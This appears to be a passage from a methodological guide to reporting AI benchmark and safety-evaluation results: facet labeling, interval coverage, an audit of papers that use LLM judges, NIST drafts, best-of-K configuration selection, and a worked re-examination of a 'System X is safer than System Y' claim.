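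| Convert to a reference condition | Independent evidence supports a correcting law. | Establishing the law and checking it on new systems | The original claim, if the law holds | Converted scores differ from scores measured directly. |
| Narrow the universe | Users will meet only the remaining conditions. | Less import, and fresh data if the results prompted the change | A smaller claim | People keep applying the score to the excluded conditions. |
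| Report separate scores | Users know which condition applies to them. | More scores, each with less data behind it | Several small claims | Users face conditions without a score, or developers quote only the best one. |
| Stop using the score | No response leaves a claim that is both accurate and useful. | A delayed decision, or a new test | None for now | Fresh data support the original claim after all. |

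## Reporting the result and checking someone else's claim

Readers need to know which response an evaluator chose. If a hospital publishes only "87 percent accurate", a patient, a buyer or another researcher can't tell under what conditions the figure holds.

### What to report

The report should open with the universe statement and then list the facets, labeling each one *sampled* (called random earlier), *fixed* or *untested*. *Untested* is for facets that the evaluator standardized, and it is the easiest label to leave out because the error doesn't show up in the data.

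Suppose the hospital's silent run used 1,000 messages from one week in October, and the assistant answered 871 correctly. The list could look like this:

| Facet | Label | Conditions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and wordings | Sampled | 1,000 messages drawn at random from one week |
| Runs | Sampled | One per message |
| Pharmacists | Sampled | Four, each marking 250 answers |
| Language | Fixed | English |
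| Follow-up questions | Fixed | None |
| Weeks | Untested | One of the thirteen that the claim covers |

Readers can judge how far to trust each variance component from the number of conditions it is based on. The pharmacist component is a rough estimate because it comes from only four people. The hospital should also say that it ran each message only once, so it can't separately estimate the variation between runs.

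The hospital should state what its interval covers. If it counts only the variation between messages, the 95 percent interval for its 87.1 percent runs from 85.0 to 89.2 and covers other messages from the same week. To cover other pharmacists too, the hospital would have to add the variation between them. Anand found that in benchmarks with one judge, resampling only the questions understated the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

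The report should also list every check that failed and what the evaluator changed as a result, with scores from before and after. For the hospital, this includes the 13-point gap for misspelled drug names. The report should also include repaired parsers, discarded variants, abandoned prompts and the number of configurations the evaluator tried.

Anyone repeating the test needs more details. Messing asks for the exact prompt text, model version, temperature, number of runs and largest variance component. Anand would add the universe of judges, the scoring protocol, whether the software stores and reuses responses, and the minimum detectable difference alongside any claimed improvement.

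### Coefficients as upper bounds

Kane advises investigators to treat a generalizability coefficient as an upper bound on validity while any facet in the claim remains untested. Suppose a leaderboard reports a coefficient of 0.90 from a study that varied the questions and runs but used one judge and one prompt. Of every 100 units of variance in the observed scores, 90 count as differences between systems. A later study finds that 20 of those 90 arise because some systems score better with that judge, and another 10 because some score better with that prompt. The remaining 60 units give a validity of 60 / 100 = 0.60 for a claim about all judges and prompts.

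For this broader claim, each newly tested facet can take something away from the 90 units but can't add to them.

A low coefficient is therefore more conclusive than a high one. If the leaderboard had reported 0.50, readers would know without a study of judges that its scores were a poor basis for the broader claim. A coefficient of 0.95 is compatible with a validity of 0.9 or 0.3. However, the bound applies to the true coefficient, and an estimate from a dozen systems may be well above or below it.

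### What published reports contain

Anand audited how researchers report comparisons that rely on language-model judges. Five search queries, fixed in advance, found 628 preprints from 2024 to 2026. Anand drew 320 at random, and a language model was able to code 312 of them. Of those, 227 compared systems using a judge. Anand instructed the model to answer each question by quoting the relevant words from the paper or writing "not stated", and not to infer anything. Anand had discarded two earlier keyword programs because they confused repeated training with repeated evaluation.

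| Information in the paper | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of test items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the researchers ran the evaluation more than once | 19.8% |
| Control for the order of answers | 15.9% |

Even the 19.8 percent is a generous count, because it includes papers that repeated calls only to swap the order of the answers. Some of the other papers may have repeated their evaluations without mentioning it, so the audit measures only how often papers report repetition.

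To check the coding, a person read 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. They disagreed about only one paper on whether the evaluation was repeated, with the person finding a statement in 16.7 percent of papers and the model in 20.0 percent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89 for this question and 0.73 overall. A second language model had agreed less well with the first, and its coding gave a share of 29 percent, compared with 15 percent from the first. Thirty papers is a small sample, but even if the share were 29 percent, most papers would not say whether the evaluation was repeated. The coding of judge versions is less certain, since the person counted 73 percent of papers as giving one and the model 53 percent.

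About 64 percent of the papers named the judge and gave the number of items, the minimum an outsider needs to estimate the smallest detectable difference. Anand suggests that these papers also tend to report more reliable results. Of their 35 usable improvements, 40 percent exceeded MT-Bench's detectable difference, compared with 24 percent of the 25 from other papers. With so few papers, that gap could easily be due to chance (its 95 percent interval is about −7 to 39 percentage points).

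Messing surveyed ten well-known benchmarks and leaderboards to see which sources of variation their published uncertainty includes:

| Benchmarks | Sources included |
|---|---|
| MMLU, Open LLM Leaderboard, MT-Bench, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI | None |
| AlpacaEval, HELM, Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard | The choice of items or votes |
| AILuminate | The judges' error rates, in the technical paper but not on the public leaderboard |

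Messing's two tables are inconsistent on whether AILuminate also accounts for the choice of items. None of the ten accounts for prompt wording, temperature or interactions. Three studies that used language models to label texts did no better.

A source of variation that an interval leaves out isn't necessarily large. In Messing's own analysis of MMLU, the general effect of rewording the prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance. But readers can easily assume that an interval covers more sources than it does. Arena-Hard's developers report that 87.4 percent of model pairs have intervals that don't overlap, compared with 22.6 percent on MT-Bench. The Arena-Hard intervals reflect only the choice of questions, for one judge with one prompt, so another judge might not separate the same pairs.

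NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft sets out voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. Its three parts cover defining the objective and choosing benchmarks to suit it, implementing and running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on March 31, and NIST appears not to have issued a final version by early December, so anyone who cites AI 800-2 should call it a draft. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another NIST draft, on a different kind of evaluation, with comments open until February 22.

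NIST's finished report on mixed models, AI 800-3, offers methods for the analysis. Messing notes that it has no D-study projections, so evaluators need another source for guidance on how many prompts or judges to use.

An international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by AISI, the network's UK member. The guidance, NAAIMES (2026), refers readers to AI 800-2, among other sources, for tests of agents. It leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so an evaluator who follows it still has to work out alone how widely a score generalizes.

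### Reporting the best of many tries

An untested facet can also be exploited by a developer who tries several configurations and reports only the best. If the scores vary around the same average and are roughly normally distributed, the expected gain from *K* configurations is:

gain = expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws × standard deviation between configurations

Messing simulated this with the variance components from ratings of political ideology on a scale from 1 to 5. A developer who tried ten configurations gained 0.26 points on average. The expected maximum of ten draws is 1.54, so the standard deviation between configurations was about 0.17 points. The same spread gives these gains for other numbers of tries:

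| Configurations tried | Expected maximum | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.26 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.42 |

The gain grows slowly after the first few tries. Going from ten tries to 27 (the number of private Llama 4 variants) raises the gain by about 30 percent, not the roughly 40 percent that Messing gives.

Averaging over conditions reduces the spread and leaves less to exploit. In the simulation, using eight prompts instead of one cut the gain by only 12 percent, because 73 percent of the exploitable variance came from general differences between judges. Using three judges with one prompt cut it by 30 percent, and using three judges with five prompts cut it by 46 percent, to about 0.14 points. A similar simulation for safety labels gave a gain of 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale, or six percentage points in the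 safe rate.

These figures assume that the developer can choose the judge. This is true of a company that runs its own tests for a launch announcement, but not of one that submits a model to an outside leaderboard. Developers can still tailor their answers to a fixed judge. Messing cites work by Zheng and colleagues (2025), whose adversarially optimized responses achieved an 86.5 percent win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

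A team can get the same gain without intending to cheat if it tries ten settings during development and publishes the best score. Part of the gain may be real if the winning setting is a system prompt that ships with the product, because customers will benefit from it too, but they get no benefit from the choice of a lenient judge. To find out how much of the gain is real, the team can test the winning configuration on new items, using judges that weren't involved in selecting it, and report that score along with the number of settings it tried.

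### "System X is safer than System Y"

Imagine that a company makes this claim on the launch page for System X. Its technical report says that X gave safe answers to 95 percent of harmful requests and Y to 91 percent. The company also shares the stored answers and a log of its tests. A reader can check each part of the claim against them:

| Part of the claim | What the company did | Result of the check |
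|---|---|---|
| System X | Tested the 1 October version with the best of five system prompts | The company chose the prompt using the same requests. |
| System Y | Tested the 1 October version without a system prompt or its maker's safety filter | Customers get Y with the filter, so this is a different system. |
| Requests | Drew 400 at random from a public list of 5,000 | Sampled |
| Runs | Collected one answer per request | Sampled, for people who ask once |
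| Judge | Used one model with one set of instructions | Untested |
| Language | Used only English | Untested |
| Kind of conversation | Sent one direct message, with no attempt to get around a refusal | Untested |
| Setting | Used a test environment | Untested |

The reader can test one of these facets with little extra work by having two more judges score the stored answers under the same instructions. The intervals use the paired formula from the earlier spelling test.

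| Judge | Only X safe | Only Y safe | X's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's judge | 30 | 14 | 4.0 | 0.8 to 7.2 |
| Second judge | 27 | 17 | 2.5 | −0.7 to 5.7 |
| Third judge | 20 | 22 | −0.5 | −3.7 to 2.7 |

The company's result is statistically significant with its own judge but not with either of the others. X's lead averages 2.0 points across the three judges. If we treat them as a sample of similar judges, the standard error from the choice of judge is 2.29 / √3 = 1.32 points. Three judges leave two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from −3.7 to 7.7, even before adding the uncertainty from the choice of requests. These data show neither that X is safer nor that the two are equally safe.

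Another problem in the log is that X was tried with five system prompts and Y with only one. X scored 95.0, 93.5, 93.0, 92.5 and 91.0 percent, an average of 93.0, so half of its four-point lead comes from picking the best prompt. If the company ships X with that prompt, some of the advantage may last, but how much can't be measured on the same 400 requests that were used to select the prompt.

The word "safer" also covers more than the test measured. A mildly rude answer and working instructions for a weapon each count as one unsafe answer, so X could have the higher safe rate and still give more dangerous answers. The test also didn't allow refused requests to be rephrased or sent again, as a determined attacker will do.

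A version that fits the evidence would read:

> We tested the 1 October versions of System X, with our system prompt, and System Y, without a system prompt or its maker's safety filter. Each answered 400 direct requests for harmful help, in English, drawn at random from one public list. Our judge marked 95 percent of X's answers and 91 percent of Y's as safe. The 95 percent interval for the difference is 0.8 to 7.2 points, and it applies only to requests from this list scored by this judge. We chose X's prompt because it scored best of five on the same requests, and the interval does not account for that choice. A second judge put X 2.5 points ahead and a third put it 0.5 points behind, and neither difference was statistically significant. We did not test other languages, longer conversations, attempts to get around refusals, or actual use.

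If the launch page has room for only one sentence, it could say that one of three judges found significantly more safe answers from X in a test of direct English requests.

To support a stronger claim, the company could first have people read the answers on which the judges disagree, using a written definition of harm with levels of severity. It could then test both systems, set up as customers receive them, on 400 new requests from the list. If X still had a clear lead based on the readers' verdicts, the company could say that X handles direct English requests of this kind more safely than Y.
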